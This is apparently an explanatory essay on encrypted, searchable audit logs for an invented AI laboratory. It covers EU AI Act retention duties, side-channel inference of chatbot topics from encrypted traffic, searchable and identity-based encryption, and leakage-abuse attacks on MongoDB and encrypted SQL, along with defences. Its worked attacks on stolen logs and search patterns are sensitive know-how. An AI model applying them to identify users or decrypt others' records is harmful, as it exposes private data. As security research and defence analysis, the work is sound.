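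The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Under Article 26(6), deployers, who use such systems in their own work, must keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise (European Commission, *Article 26*).

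These duties do not apply yet, because the amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the sections containing both articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I. A system already on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Both Commission pages show the wording of spring 2026, so a compliance team should check it against the amended Act.

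A general-purpose chatbot isn't high-risk under the Act merely because somebody could use it to screen job applicants, but a customer who builds a high-risk system on the laboratory's model may want logs that satisfy the Act. Giving each account a new key every month would help. If the key service destroys January's keys at the end of July, every January record stays readable for between six and seven months. The service also needs a way to delete a key early when data protection law requires it, and a legal hold that stops deletion during an investigation. The log's private key needs a tested backup, because a log that nobody can decrypt would hardly meet a duty to keep records.

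### Sizes and timing

Record encryption hides the words but leaves their length visible, which can be enough to identify a topic. Chatbots usually send an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time while the model is still generating it. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, adds a fixed number of bytes to each message. If that number is 100, the token "illegal" produces a message of 107 bytes and "yes" one of 103. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues reconstructed answers by using a language model to guess sentences that fit the sequence of token lengths.

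McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tried to identify only the subject of a conversation. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, then asked 28 commercial models each version 100 times, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions per model. They trained classifiers on the sizes of the encrypted messages and the intervals between them, and tested them on 20 unseen versions of the money laundering question. The score combined how many target conversations a classifier found with how many of its alarms were correct. The best classifier scored at least 97% for 17 of the 28 models, and 71% for the most resistant one. For most models, message sizes were much more revealing than timing.

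The paper's more worrying figures are projections. For a network with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering, McDonald and Bar Or estimate that an eavesdropper could find 5–20% of the target conversations on 17 models with no false alarms. They recommend interpreting this conservatively, and their sample is too small to establish that there would be no false alarms. Even if a classifier raised none on the 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about one in 3,900 (at 95% confidence). At that rate, an eavesdropper who found 20% of the target conversations would be right in about 7% of alarms. However, a real eavesdropper might do better by collecting more training data and watching the same person repeatedly.

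The researchers tried three defences, and none removed the leak. The defences worked unusually poorly on versions of GPT-4o mini, where adding text of random length reduced the score from 97.5% to 92.9% and sending tokens in groups of five reduced it from 98.2% to 94.8%. Injecting fake messages had a similar effect but doubled or tripled the traffic. Grouping tokens helped much more on most of the other models in that test, but Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models already sent more than four tokens at a time and the attack still reached scores of 99% on them. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced defences, and that there was no sign that anyone had used the attack.

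An audit log can preserve the same pattern for months. If the laboratory writes an encrypted record for every chunk of an answer, with its exact time, anyone who steals one backup gets the chunk sizes and intervals for every customer without tapping a network. Writing one record per finished answer removes the sequence and leaves only the total length.

Padding hides most of that length. The software could round each record up to 1, 4, 16 or 64 KB, so an observer learns only which of four sizes it had. However, a record of 1.1 KB would then take up 4 KB. Batching wastes less space. A machine that encrypts a minute's records together has about 231 KB of data, and padding this to 256 KB adds only 11%. But whoever decrypts the batch can read all 116 records, so batching doesn't suit a search that should open only the matching ones. It is therefore better to pad prompts and answers individually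 and to batch routine system messages.

Many logging systems compress data before encrypting it, which creates another leak. If a batch contains the secret project name "heron" and a customer sends the word "heron" in a prompt, the batch compresses slightly better than if the customer had sent "eagle". A customer who can see batch sizes could test guesses this way. Compressing each customer's text separately prevents this.

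### Decrypting everything

The simplest way to search an encrypted log is to decrypt it and scan the text. This is also the only method described here that can find words that were not indexed. At 4 GB per second, a single processor core can decrypt one day's 100 GB in 25 seconds. Six months of records come to 18.3 TB, and reading them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection alone takes about four hours.

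A full scan reveals nothing to the storage server about what the investigator was looking for. But Waters and colleagues objected in 2004 that it decrypts every record, so people may see records unrelated to the investigation. It also forces the holder of the decryption key, which should be one of the best-protected parts of the system, to process the whole log online. Faster processors have since made this workload less of a problem, but a scan may still expose unrelated records.

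The laboratory's 300 machines produce 79 million interval keys in six months. A hardware module that decrypts 1,000 keys per second would need 22 hours to decrypt them all, which would inconvenience an investigator but also usefully slow down a thief.

### Keyed tags and encrypted indexes

A keyed tag is a short fingerprint of a keyword, made with a secret key k, such as HMAC(k, "user:m.ortega"), and stored with the record. Investigators can search tags as they would deterministically encrypted fields, and the tags likewise reveal which records share a keyword. With 10 keywords per record and 16 bytes per tag, the tags take up 8 GB a day.

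The logging machine has to hold the key k, so an intruder can calculate the tag for any keyword they guess and find old records that contain it. To limit the damage, the machine can change the key daily, calculating each new key by hashing the previous day's and then erasing the old one. An intruder then cannot produce tags for earlier days. With daily keys, a six-month search needs 183 tags per keyword, and repeated keywords are recognisable only within a single day.

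Searchable encryption avoids storing repeated values by giving each occurrence of a keyword its own random-looking entry. In the following example, "user:m.ortega" appears in records 118, 2040 and 7731, and F is a keyed hash such as HMAC:

1. Setup. From the index key k, the software derives two keys for the keyword w: K₁ = F(k, 1, w) and K₂ = F(k, 2, w). It encrypts the number 118 under K₂ and stores it under the label F(K₁, 0). It stores 2040 under F(K₁, 1) and 7731 under F(K₁, 2). It does the same for every other keyword and sorts all the entries by label, which mixes them together.
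2. Search token. The investigator's software sends K₁ and K₂ to the server, but not k or the keyword itself.
3. Lookup. The server calculates F(K₁, 0), finds that entry and decrypts 118. It continues with 1 and 2, finds nothing under F(K₁, 3), and returns the three encrypted records.

The search takes four lookups even if the index has billions of entries. The laboratory adds 500 million entries a day, which take up 16 GB at 32 bytes each. Someone who steals a copy of the index can count its entries but can't tell which belong together. Searching reveals the access pattern to the server, and later sections explain what attackers can do with that pattern and how much overhead hiding it adds.

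*SELL v1.0* (Jalali and Davenport, 2019) describes a logging library built around an index that accepts new entries. In a test using unoptimised Python, a keyword search took about 10 milliseconds. The test log had 10,000 lines, while the laboratory writes 50 million lines a day.

As with tags, the logging machine holds the index key, so it can search everything it has indexed. Starting a new index each day, with its key derived by hashing, again protects earlier days. If each of the 300 machines has its own key, a six-month search for one keyword requires 54,900 tokens (one per machine per day), or about 3.5 MB.

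### An escrow agent and one capability per keyword

Waters and colleagues wanted to let an investigator find and decrypt only the records that match one keyword. In their design, an escrow agent holds a master secret and takes no part in daily operations. An investigator who wants to know what m.ortega did asks the agent for a search capability for "user:m.ortega". The label "user:" distinguishes records of that person's actions from records in which somebody else mentions the name.

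The symmetric version uses only fast hashing and secret-key encryption. The escrow agent gives each server a secret S. For each record, the server picks a random record key K and a random number r, and encrypts the record under K. For each keyword w it calculates

a = F(S, w), b = F(a, r), c = b ⊕ (flag | K),

where the flag is a fixed string and the bar joins it to K. The server stores r and the values c, and forgets K. The capability for a keyword is a. The investigator uses it to calculate b for every record and XORs the result with each c. If the answer begins with the flag, the rest of it is the record key.

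In a small example, the flag is 0000, K is 1011 and b is 01100101, so the server stores c = 01101110. XORing c with the right b gives 00001011, which begins with the flag, so the key is 1011. A wrong keyword gives a random result, which begins with 0000 one time in 16. With a 32-bit flag, testing a day's 500 million values would produce a false match about once every nine days, and decrypting the record with the false key would fail. Because r is different for each record, the stored values show no repetition.

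Anyone who takes over the server defeats this scheme, because they can use S to produce the capability for any keyword. They wouldn't need to guess many keywords. If nearly every record carries the keyword "model:v7", they can use that one capability to decrypt nearly all the records the server has ever written.

Waters and colleagues considered replacing S regularly, but found three drawbacks. The escrow agent would need a live connection to the servers, each capability would need a part for every server and every update, and an intruder might impersonate a server to receive the next secret. Deriving each day's secret by hashing the previous day's would avoid the live connection and protect earlier days, but not later ones.

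### Keywords as public keys

The second version uses identity-based encryption, in which any text can serve as a public key. For each keyword, the server encrypts the flag and the record key, using the keyword as the public key. Only the escrow agent can create the matching private key, which is the search capability.

The mathematics relies on a pairing, a function e that takes two points on an elliptic curve and satisfies e(aP, bQ) = e(P, Q)^(ab). The escrow agent picks a master secret s and publishes two points, P₀ and P₁ = sP₀. A hash function turns the keyword into a point Q. To encrypt the message m = (flag | K), the server picks a random number r and stores

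rP₀ and m ⊕ H(e(Q, P₁)^r).

The capability is the point sQ. The investigator calculates e(sQ, rP₀), which equals e(Q, P₀)^(sr), the value the server used, and so recovers m.

In a toy version, the points are ordinary numbers and the exponents multiply. Take P₀ = 1, s = 3, Q = 5 and r = 4, so P₁ = 3. The server calculates Q × P₁ × r = 5 × 3 × 4 = 60. The investigator receives sQ = 15 and calculates 15 × 4 = 60. With such small numbers, anybody could work out s from P₁. Today's computers can't feasibly do this on a suitable elliptic curve, but someone with a large quantum computer could, and could then decrypt every record in an old copy of the log.

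The server stores only public values and discards each record key, so taking it over does not help an intruder read earlier entries. The stored values do not reveal which keyword produced them. An investigator cannot combine several capabilities to create one for a new keyword.

The escrow agent still has to refuse capabilities for common keywords such as "model:v7". Waters and colleagues offer an alternative in which the server leaves K out of the keyword values and encrypts it under another of the escrow agent's public keys. The investigator can then find matching records but has to ask the agent again to open them. The account keys described earlier work with either arrangement if K opens only the outer layer of a record.

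### What the search costs

Waters and colleagues tested their system as an audit log for database queries on a 2.8 GHz Pentium IV. Encrypting for a new keyword took 180 milliseconds (ms). The server then cached the pairing result, so encrypting for that keyword again took 5 ms. Searching took 81 ms per log entry because the server used the same r for all of an entry's keywords, so the investigator needed only one pairing to test them.

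At that speed, searching one day of the laboratory's log would take about 47 days on one such processor, or 68 minutes on 1,000. Writing the log would also take a lot of computation. Even with every keyword in the cache, 500 million encryptions a day would keep 29 of these processors busy around the clock.

The cache lists keywords in plaintext, so an intruder who reads it learns which accounts and tools have appeared in the log, though not in which records. To reduce this leak, the laboratory could clear the cache often, or fill it with every account name, whether or not the account has been active.

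Hardware and software have improved greatly since 2004. A cautious estimate is that a current processor core needs about 1 ms for a pairing, even on stronger curves than those in the test. Searching one day of the log would then take 14 hours on one core or 50 seconds on 1,000, and searching six months would take about two and a half hours on 1,000 cores. That is acceptable for an occasional inquiry but too slow for a safety team that runs dozens of searches a day.

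A block index, which Waters and colleagues described but had not yet built, cuts the work further. The server groups records into blocks of, say, 1,000. For each distinct keyword in a block, it encrypts one list of the matching records' numbers and keys. If the server also reuses r, a search needs only one pairing per block. Searching a day's log then requires 50,000 pairings instead of 50 million, which takes 50 seconds on a single core at 1 ms per pairing.

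However, the length of an encrypted list shows how many records in the block share a keyword. If each item is 36 bytes and one list is 10,800 bytes, an observer knows that some keyword appears in 300 of the 1,000 records, and may guess that the keyword belongs to an automated service. Waters and colleagues recommend smaller blocks, which reveal less but need more pairings. The server could also pad the lists to a few fixed lengths.

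For the laboratory, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Search secret on the logging machine | Work to search one day | What a stolen copy of the log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrypt and scan | None | Decrypting 100 GB | Sizes and times of records |
| Keyed tags | Tag key | One index lookup | Also which records share a keyword |
| Encrypted index | Index key | One lookup per match | Also the total number of index entries |
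| Waters and colleagues, symmetric | Server secret | 50 million hashes | Also the number of keywords in each record |
| The same, identity-based | None | 50 million pairings | Also the number of keywords in each record |
| The same, with a block index | None | 50,000 pairings | Also how often keywords occur in each block |

### Limiting a search to certain dates

A capability in the design of Waters and colleagues has no time limit. An investigator who receives one for an incident in March can use it on last year's records and on next year's. *Time-Scoped Searching of Encrypted Audit Logs* (Davis, Monrose and Reiter, 2004) describes a design that restricts searches by time. Every record contains, for each of its keywords, an encrypted pointer to the previous record with the same keyword. At the end of each period, such as a day, the server writes an anchor record with pointers for all the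 keywords used in that period. Opening an anchor record requires a separate time key.

An investigator with permission for March and April receives the capability for the keyword and the time keys for those two months. The search starts at the last anchor in April and follows the pointers back. It stops at the beginning of March because the investigator cannot open February's anchors. Each pointer also contains a hash of the record it leads to, so the investigator will notice if an intruder has altered or removed a record from a period before the intruder arrived. Records from the period in which the intruder arrives do not have the same protection.

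Davis and colleagues tested the idea on about 27,000 intrusion alerts and on artificial logs with 30,000 entries. On the artificial logs, their method needed roughly 10 times fewer identity-based decryptions than the block index for a keyword that appeared in 5% of records, and about 40 times fewer for one that appeared in less than 1%. For the block index, they counted a separate decryption for every keyword in a block, but reusing r would reduce these to one pairing per block.

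Linked records could therefore lose their advantage in a short search at the laboratory's scale. If the log has a million distinct keywords a day, the investigator might have to try a million pointers in an anchor to find the right one, compared with 50,000 pairings for a day's block indexes. Over six months, linked records would probably be faster, because once the investigator has found a recent match, the pointers lead straight to the older ones, while the block indexes would require more than nine million pairings. But if the keyword last appeared months ago, the investigator has to search each day's anchor until the first match, with up to a million attempts per day.

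## What repeated values reveal

Anyone who copies a log with deterministically encrypted fields or keyed tags can count how often each encrypted value occurs and compare the counts with published statistics. If a field has few possible values, this comparison is often enough to reveal the whole column. Newer schemes hide repetition until somebody searches, but the database that runs them may write the same information to its own logs.

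### A frequency attack on violation categories

The invented laboratory's filters flag 100,000 records a month and put each in one of five categories. The laboratory encrypts the category deterministically so that staff can search for it. It also publishes a half-yearly report that gives each category's share. A thief with a stolen backup counts the encrypted values and sets them beside the latest report:

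| Encrypted value | Records in the stolen log | Share in the public report | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71c0…3e | 41,200 | 43% | fraud |
| d95a…08 | 26,900 | 25% | harassment |
| 06bf…c4 | 18,300 | 19% | malware |
| ae12…97 | 9,800 | 9% | self-harm |
| 5d48…6b | 3,800 | 4% | weapons |

The thief sorts both lists and pairs them by rank. If the published shares still hold, the probability of seeing these counts is proportional to the product of the shares, each raised to the power of its paired count. Swapping "self-harm" and "weapons" would multiply that probability by (4/9)^6,000, or about 10^-2,113, so chance variation hardly matters. A change in customers' behaviour is more likely to mislead the thief. If malware has overtaken harassment since the report, the thief will mislabel both.

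The thief now knows the category of every flagged record, though not what the customer wrote. Because the time is readable to the minute, the thief can also chart weapons flags hour by hour. Changing the key daily limits the damage from keyed tags but gives little protection here, because an average day has about 327 self-harm records and 127 weapons records, and those counts are easy to tell apart.

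### Account names

Except for unusually busy accounts, such as automated services, the thief cannot identify accounts by counting how often each encrypted name appears. The laboratory's 20 million accounts produce 50 million records a day, an average of 2.5 each, so many accounts have the same count. There is also no public report of how often each person uses the service to compare with the counts.

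Deterministic encryption still links all of one user's records, and a few outside facts may then identify the user. Suppose a journalist posts three timestamped screenshots of her conversations. About 34,700 records fall in each minute. If all accounts were equally active and independent, about 60 would appear by chance in both of the first two minutes, but on average only 0.1 would appear in all three. An account that appears in all three is therefore probably hers. The thief can then look up when else she used the service and which of her prompts the filters flagged. Heavy users appear in more minutes, so the thief may need a fourth or fifth screenshot to rule them out.

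A daily key helps much more here than with categories. If the screenshots come from three different days, the thief cannot connect them, and identifying the journalist on one day reveals only that day's records.

### Columns that preserve order

Naveed, Kamara and Wright introduced attacks of this kind on encrypted database columns in *Inference Attacks on Property-Preserving Encrypted Databases* (2015). Their targets included deterministic encryption and order-preserving encryption, which gives larger values larger ciphertexts so a server can answer a search such as "risk score above 7". In an example from Lacharité's *Building and breaking encrypted search schemes for ordered data*, the values 3, 1, 15, 41 and 1 become 182, 84, 2307, 8932 and 84.

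A thief can sort these ciphertexts as easily as the server can. If the laboratory scores risk from 1 to 10 and every score occurs at least once, the smallest ciphertext must stand for 1, the next for 2, and so on, so the thief can read the column without any public statistics.

### How MongoDB hides repetition

MongoDB's Queryable Encryption avoids visible repetition. Gui and colleagues describe it as the first searchable encryption built into a widely used database. They analysed the preview that MongoDB released in 2022, in which the scheme works roughly as follows. Here, records 118 and 2040 both have the category "malware":

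1. The client, which holds the keys, derives several tokens from the field's key and the word "malware". It sends them to the server with the encrypted record.
2. The server keeps a counter for each value. Record 118 gets the number 1 and record 2040 the number 2. The server encrypts each number and stores it in an index under a label that it calculates from a token and the entry's position. The two labels look unrelated.
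3. The server also gives each record a tag, calculated from another token and the record's number.
4. To search for "malware", the client sends the tokens again. The server finds that the highest number is 2, recalculates the tags for 1 and 2, and returns the two records.

The server stores the tokens only in encrypted form, so a thief who copies just the records and the index sees no repeated values.

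Every insertion enlarges the index and its supporting data. In one of Gui and colleagues' tests, a single supporting collection reached 1 GB after about 650,000 records. MongoDB therefore provides a clean-up operation called compaction. The client sends a key that decrypts the stored tokens, and the server replaces each value's separate index entries with a single entry that holds the highest number.

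### What the database's own logs recorded

MongoDB writes every change to an operation log, which other servers use to keep their copies of the database identical. In the preview, compaction dealt with one value at a time and logged each as a separate transaction. With invented labels, and a third record in the category "fraud", a simplified log might look like this:

| Transaction | Logged changes | What a thief can infer |
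|---|---|---|
| 101 | Insert label 7f2a; insert record 118 | 7f2a belongs to record 118 |
| 105 | Insert label c09e; insert record 2040 | c09e belongs to record 2040 |
| 106 | Insert label 41d7; insert record 7731 | 41d7 belongs to record 7731 |
| 211 | Delete labels 7f2a and c09e | Records 118 and 2040 have the same category |
| 212 | Delete label 41d7 | Record 7731 probably has a different one |

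If administrators had turned on detailed logging, a second log, the query log, revealed the same thing without a compaction. A search for "malware" reads 7f2a and c09e in one transaction, which shows that they belong together. In either case, one copy of the server's disk was enough to reveal the link.

The operation log was slightly less precise than the table suggests. MongoDB splits each value's records among five counters at random so that several clients can insert the same value at once. Compaction therefore revealed up to five groups per value, and the thief had to work out which groups belonged together. The query log showed a value's groups together because a search has to read all five counters.

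### What Gui and colleagues recovered

The researchers targeted six fields of the 2013 American Community Survey, a US census survey: race, state, birthplace, place of work, class of worker and occupation. They used samples of 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million records. The attacker had the 2012 survey, which covers different households, as background knowledge. The query-log attack relied on 100, 300 or 500 searches made by the client on each field. The operation-log attack needed one compaction and no searches.

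The attack begins with a random guess at which value each group represents. It repeatedly changes a few guesses and keeps a change if it makes the observed counts more likely. It occasionally accepts a worse guess to avoid getting stuck. It works on each field separately at first, then on up to three together, which lets it use connections between them. For example, people born in Texas often work in nearby states, so knowing one field helps to identify the other. Each attack finished within a day.

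Gui and colleagues report that the attack identified 20% to 100% of the groups and recovered the field value for 40% to 100% of the records. The share of records is higher because common values are easier to identify. For race, the attack missed many of the 100 categories but recovered the field for nearly all records, since a few categories cover most people. Among birthplaces, it could easily recognise Texas, which appears in 6.06% of records, but Cyprus was too rare to identify.

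Some individual results fall below the summary ranges. When 300 searches were spread evenly over the possible birthplaces and the attacker had no information about lengths, the attacker observed 75.2% of the birthplaces and identified only 12.0%.

These rates come from simulated leakage. Inserting 3 million records into a real MongoDB database took at least four days with the query log on, and the researchers wanted 100 databases for each setting, so they calculated from the plaintext which records the logs would show to be equal. This seems reasonable because the logs record equality exactly, which leaves little noise to model. For the groups that compaction reveals, however, they could only check that the simulation produced a consistent number of groups.

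Ciphertext lengths made the attack considerably stronger. MongoDB encrypted values without padding, and each ciphertext was 215 bytes longer than its plaintext. The names of the survey's 480 occupations have 91 different lengths, and those of its 10 classes of worker have nine, so length alone almost identifies the class. Three of the laboratory's categories ("fraud", "self-harm" and "harassment") also each have a unique length. "Malware" and "weapons" both have seven letters, but an attacker could tell them apart because their counts differ by a factor of nearly five.

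### Whether the attack works on current releases

Gui and colleagues reported their attacks to MongoDB in October 2022. The attacks still worked on versions up to a February 2023 release candidate. MongoDB then redesigned the scheme for version 7.0, which is incompatible with the preview. The Stack (2023) covered the production release that August and a technical paper that lists insiders and stolen credentials among the threats the product should address.

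The paper also addressed the criticism that MongoDB had published no security proof or detailed description. MongoDB's *Cryptography Research Group* now lists a formal design and analysis from 2023 and an overview of the threat model and performance from 2024. Seny Kamara, a co-author of the 2015 attacks, heads the group, and its later papers include several on measuring leakage.

MongoDB's development ticket *Implement v2 changes to Queryable Encryption Compact* describes the change most relevant to the operation-log attack. The server now reads a set of old index labels into memory, compacts all the values, and only then deletes the old entries. The deletions should therefore no longer be grouped by value, so the published attack should fail. This is an inference from the ticket, and nobody appears to have published a retest.

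According to its current documentation, MongoDB also now leaves reads and writes on encrypted collections out of the slow-query log and the profiler, a tool that records database activity. The project behind these restrictions named both as possible sources of leakage, along with auditing and several diagnostic commands. It did not name the operation log, so protection there depends mainly on the new compaction method.

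MongoDB now promises less than it advertised in 2022. Its *Queryable Encryption Features* warns that the product does not defend against an attacker who has continuous access, or who obtains both a copy of the database and its query logs. The warning applies especially to range searches, where even a few logged queries may be enough. A laboratory that wants to search risk scores by range should take particular care to protect its query logs.

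To test the release a laboratory uses, an assessor can insert 1,000 records with known categories, search for each category, run a compaction and copy everything on the server's disk. If any transaction groups labels or records by category, the leak is still there.

### Searches and joins in encrypted SQL

SQL is the standard language for querying databases that store data in tables. *Leakage-Abuse Attacks Against Structured Encryption for SQL* (Hoover, Ng and colleagues, 2024) studies newer schemes that let a server run two common SQL operations on encrypted tables. A select finds the rows with a given value, and a join combines rows from two tables that have the same value in a chosen column. The schemes use randomised encryption, so a persistent attacker learns which rows share a value only when somebody runs a query.

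Matching by rank fails if staff have searched for only some of the values. Imagine that the laboratory's investigators search for two categories and get 18,300 and 3,800 results. By rank, these would be "fraud" and "harassment", the two most common categories. Hoover and colleagues also take account of the rows that no search has returned. For groups of sizes c₁ to c_m, the probability of a set of guesses is proportional to

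p₁^c₁ × … × p_m^c_m × R^u,

where p is the known share of the value guessed for each group, R is the combined share of all remaining values and u is the number of rows not yet returned. The laboratory has 77,900 such rows. Guessing "fraud" and "harassment" leaves only 32% of the expected total to account for them, while guessing "malware" and "weapons" leaves 77%. The second pair is more likely by a factor of over 10^20,000.

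Trying every combination would take too long when a column has many values. The best solution never gives a larger group a rarer value than a smaller group, so the attack considers only combinations that follow this rule. The attack took less than 40 seconds on a laptop.

Hoover and colleagues tested the attack on Chicago's public records of taxi trips, shared rides, crimes and road accidents. They assumed the city began encrypting its tables in 2019, and gave the attacker the 2018 data as background. The attack identified less than 5% of the values searched for in the crime table's police beat column, which has 274 values with fairly similar counts. On columns with fewer values and more uneven counts, it typically identified 10–40%. For taxi districts and speed limits, it often recovered more than half of the rows.

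A join leaks more than a select because it links groups of equal values in two tables. Suppose the laboratory joins its flagged records with its account list by country. Two countries each produce 4% of the flagged records, but one has 1% of the accounts and the other 6%. The join reveals which group of flagged records goes with which group of accounts, so an attacker can use the account shares to tell the two countries apart. In most of the Chicago tests, the best join attacks identified 30–40% of the values and over 60% of the rows. A single join was enough, whereas selects reveal one value at a time. If every value occurs only once in each column, the counts revealed by a join don't help the attacker.

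These results also come from simulated leakage, because the schemes had no implementations to attack. Hoover and colleagues caution against drawing general conclusions from particular datasets, but they still find that the newer schemes are often not much more secure than those that encrypt columns deterministically. Their select attack also works on many searchable encryption schemes, so the encrypted index suggested for the laboratory's audit log would be vulnerable once staff start using it.

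### Defences

The simplest defence is not to index fields with few values. These fields are the most exposed to an attacker who counts repeated values, and they benefit least from an index, because a search for "fraud" returns 41% of the flagged records. A month's flagged records, at 2 KB each, take up 200 MB, and a trusted machine can decrypt them in about a twentieth of a second and then filter them by category. The laboratory can therefore store the category under randomised encryption and index only fields such as the account name, where a search returns few records. Indexing fewer fields also gives an attacker fewer connections to exploit.

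Where an index is necessary, replacing the category names with codes of equal length removes the length leak with almost no overhead. The census survey already uses such codes, so Gui and colleagues had to replace them with the full text to test the effect of lengths.

Padding with dummy records hides the counts but adds records to store. *ShieldDB* (2020) describes an encrypted document database that uses padding against attackers with background knowledge. To give all five categories the same count, the laboratory would need 106,000 dummies for its 100,000 real records. It could instead add dummies until harassment has as many records as fraud, and self-harm and weapons each have as many as malware. This takes 37,300 dummies, but an attacker can still tell which of the two groups a record belongs to. The dummies also need believable times and accounts, or an attacker could remove them before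 counting.

Frequency smoothing gives common values more ciphertexts than rare ones. Lacharité's version replaces each value with one of several codes, chosen at random, and then encrypts the code deterministically. With 100 codes distributed according to the public report, fraud would get 43 and weapons 4. In the stolen log, each fraud ciphertext would appear about 958 times and each weapons ciphertext about 950 times, so a thief could not tell them apart by counting.

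The method depends on forecasting each category's share accurately. Harassment made up 26.9% of the flagged records instead of the expected 25%, so each of its 25 ciphertexts appears about 1,076 times. Chance would typically shift that count by only about 31. A thief could therefore separate most harassment and self-harm records from the other three categories, but could not tell harassment from self-harm.

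Smoothing also protects mainly against a snapshot attacker. A search for "weapons" must send the server four ciphertexts and a search for "fraud" must send 43, so anyone watching the searches can identify the category by counting the ciphertexts. Lacharité analyses only one column at a time, so that analysis doesn't show how well smoothing withstands attacks that combine several fields.

None of these measures makes it safe to neglect the database's own logs. Gui and colleagues considered three remedies and found drawbacks in each:

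- Administrators can switch off the query log, but they need it to diagnose faults, and the operation log is essential for keeping servers synchronised.
- Shuffling or batching the entries would confuse the attack but make both logs harder to use.
- Encrypting the logs with a key on the same server does not help if the thief copies the key as well. If the client holds the key, it may have to stay online for long periods, because databases often delay writing logs until the server is less busy.

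A laboratory can still reduce the risk from stolen drives and backups by encrypting the disk under a key from a separate key service. It should leave detailed query logging off and delete any diagnostic logs soon after a fault is fixed. It should also keep the operation log only as long as its replicas need it and exclude it from long-term backups. The attack on the preview had to match each deletion with an earlier insertion, so if the log no longer contains the insertions, a thief may learn the group sizes but not which records are in each group.

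## What searches reveal, and what it costs to hide them

Each search of an encrypted index shows the server which records match, and after enough searches an attacker can sometimes work out the keywords. In an audit log, those keywords show whom or what the investigators suspect. Oblivious RAM stores data in a way that hides which records a search reads. This prevents much of the leakage, but it multiplies the traffic and still reveals how many records each search returns.

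### Matching searches to keywords

Suppose an intruder has spent a week on the invented laboratory's log server. Investigators have searched for three keywords, "weights", "export" and "payroll". The intruder sees three search tokens, A, B and C, and the encrypted records that each one returns. A debugging file that leaked last year also gives the intruder 1,000 older log records in plaintext, to compare with 1,000 of the new encrypted ones. Each keyword appears in about 40 of the older records and each search returns about 40 of the new ones, so frequency analysis doesn't help. The overlaps do:

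| Keywords | Older records containing both | Searches | New records returned by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| export, weights | 25 | A, C | 24 |
| export, payroll | 12 | A, B | 11 |
| payroll, weights | 1 | B, C | 2 |

"Payroll" and "weights" almost never occur together, and searches B and C almost never return the same record, so B and C must be those two words and A must be "export". A shares about twice as many records with C as with B, so C is "weights" and B is "payroll".

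Three keywords allow only six possible matchings, but 500 allow more than 10^1,134, which is too many to try. Attackers therefore start with a rough guess and improve it step by step, as in the attack on MongoDB. Some attacks, including that one, need only text that resembles the encrypted records, while others need plaintext copies of some of the records themselves, which are much harder to get.

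### How much the attacker has to know

Islam, Kuzu and Kantarcioglu published the first attack based on such overlaps in 2012 and reported high success rates. *Revisiting Leakage Abuse Attacks* (Blackstone, Kamara and Moataz, 2020) points out serious flaws in that experiment. The attacker's sample was not independent of the encrypted data, and the searches covered only 2,500 of about 77,000 keywords. When Cash and colleagues repeated the attack in 2015 with independent data, it recovered no searches. It worked reasonably well only for an attacker who already had at least 95% of the client's records in plaintext.

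Cash and colleagues also designed a better attack, which starts with the number of results. If only one keyword occurs in 317 records and a search returns 317 records, the attacker knows the keyword. The attacker then identifies the remaining searches by how many records their results share with those of the searches already identified. Even an improved version of this attack needed 75% of the records to recover 40% of the searches.

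Blackstone and colleagues consider both attacks mostly of theoretical interest. They doubt that an attacker could realistically get 75% of a store that its owner has encrypted. They also noticed that earlier tests had used only the most common keywords. For keywords in fewer than 20 documents, neither attack recovered anything, even when the attacker had every document.

Their own attacks need far less knowledge. The most successful one works by elimination. Suppose the attacker knows the text of five log records and can recognise their encrypted versions, and a search returns records 2 and 4 along with 38 unknown ones. The attacker can rule out "export", which appears in records 2, 4 and 5, because a search for it would also have returned record 5. "Visa" appears only in record 2, so a search for it would not have returned record 4. "Weights" appears in records 2 and 4 and no other known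 record, so it remains a candidate. The attacker also checks that the known records make up a plausible share of the results, and once a keyword has been matched to one search, removes it from the candidates for all the others.

In tests on e-mails from the energy company Enron, an attacker who knew 5% of the messages recovered about 70% of the searches for common keywords. For keywords that occurred in only one message, the attacker recovered about 20% of searches when they knew every message, and almost none when they knew less than 10%. Each test used 150 searches, usually drawn from a list of 500 keywords. Blackstone and colleagues estimate that knowing 1% of a collection of several gigabytes might be enough to identify searches for common keywords. The laboratory's logs are larger than that, growing by 100 GB a day.

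Customers of an AI service know part of its log because they typed it. A business customer that accounts for 1% of the laboratory's traffic knows the contents of many of its 500,000 records a day. If that customer also compromised the log server, it could recognise many of those records by their arrival times.

However, Blackstone and colleagues assume that the attacker knows a random sample, whereas a customer's records reflect that customer's business and never contain another account's name. The customer might identify a search for a common tool or topic, but could not use this attack to identify a search for "user:m.ortega". An employee with an old plaintext export of the whole log would be much better placed to identify such searches.

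### Searches for several keywords

An investigator may want only the records that contain all three of an account name, a tool and the outcome "denied". Fast schemes look up the rarest keyword first, then keep the records that also contain the others. This reveals to the server how many records contain the rarest keyword and whether two searches start with the same keyword.

The attack in *S-Leak* (Su, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to avoid testing every combination. It identifies the rarest keyword in each search, discards combinations that people seldom search for, and chooses among the rest by comparing overlaps and search frequencies. In a test of 161,700 three-keyword searches, the number of possible sets of three from 100 keywords, it recovered at least one keyword in 95.15% of searches, at least two in 82.57% and all three in 58%. With 200 keywords and the Enron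 e-mails, it recovered at least one keyword in 85% of searches and all three in 34%.

The attacker in these tests had many advantages. Su and colleagues split each e-mail collection in half, encrypted one half and gave the attacker the other. They simulated the searches from Google Trends, which publishes how often people search for particular words, and let the attacker use the figures for the same period. Even when the figures were almost four years out of date, the attack typically found at least one keyword in more than half of the searches.

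The attacker also saw as many as 100,000 searches. A safety team that runs 50 a day would need five and a half years to run that many, and nobody publishes search trends for internal investigations. Automated monitoring is more exposed because a program that searches the log every five seconds would reach 100,000 in six days.

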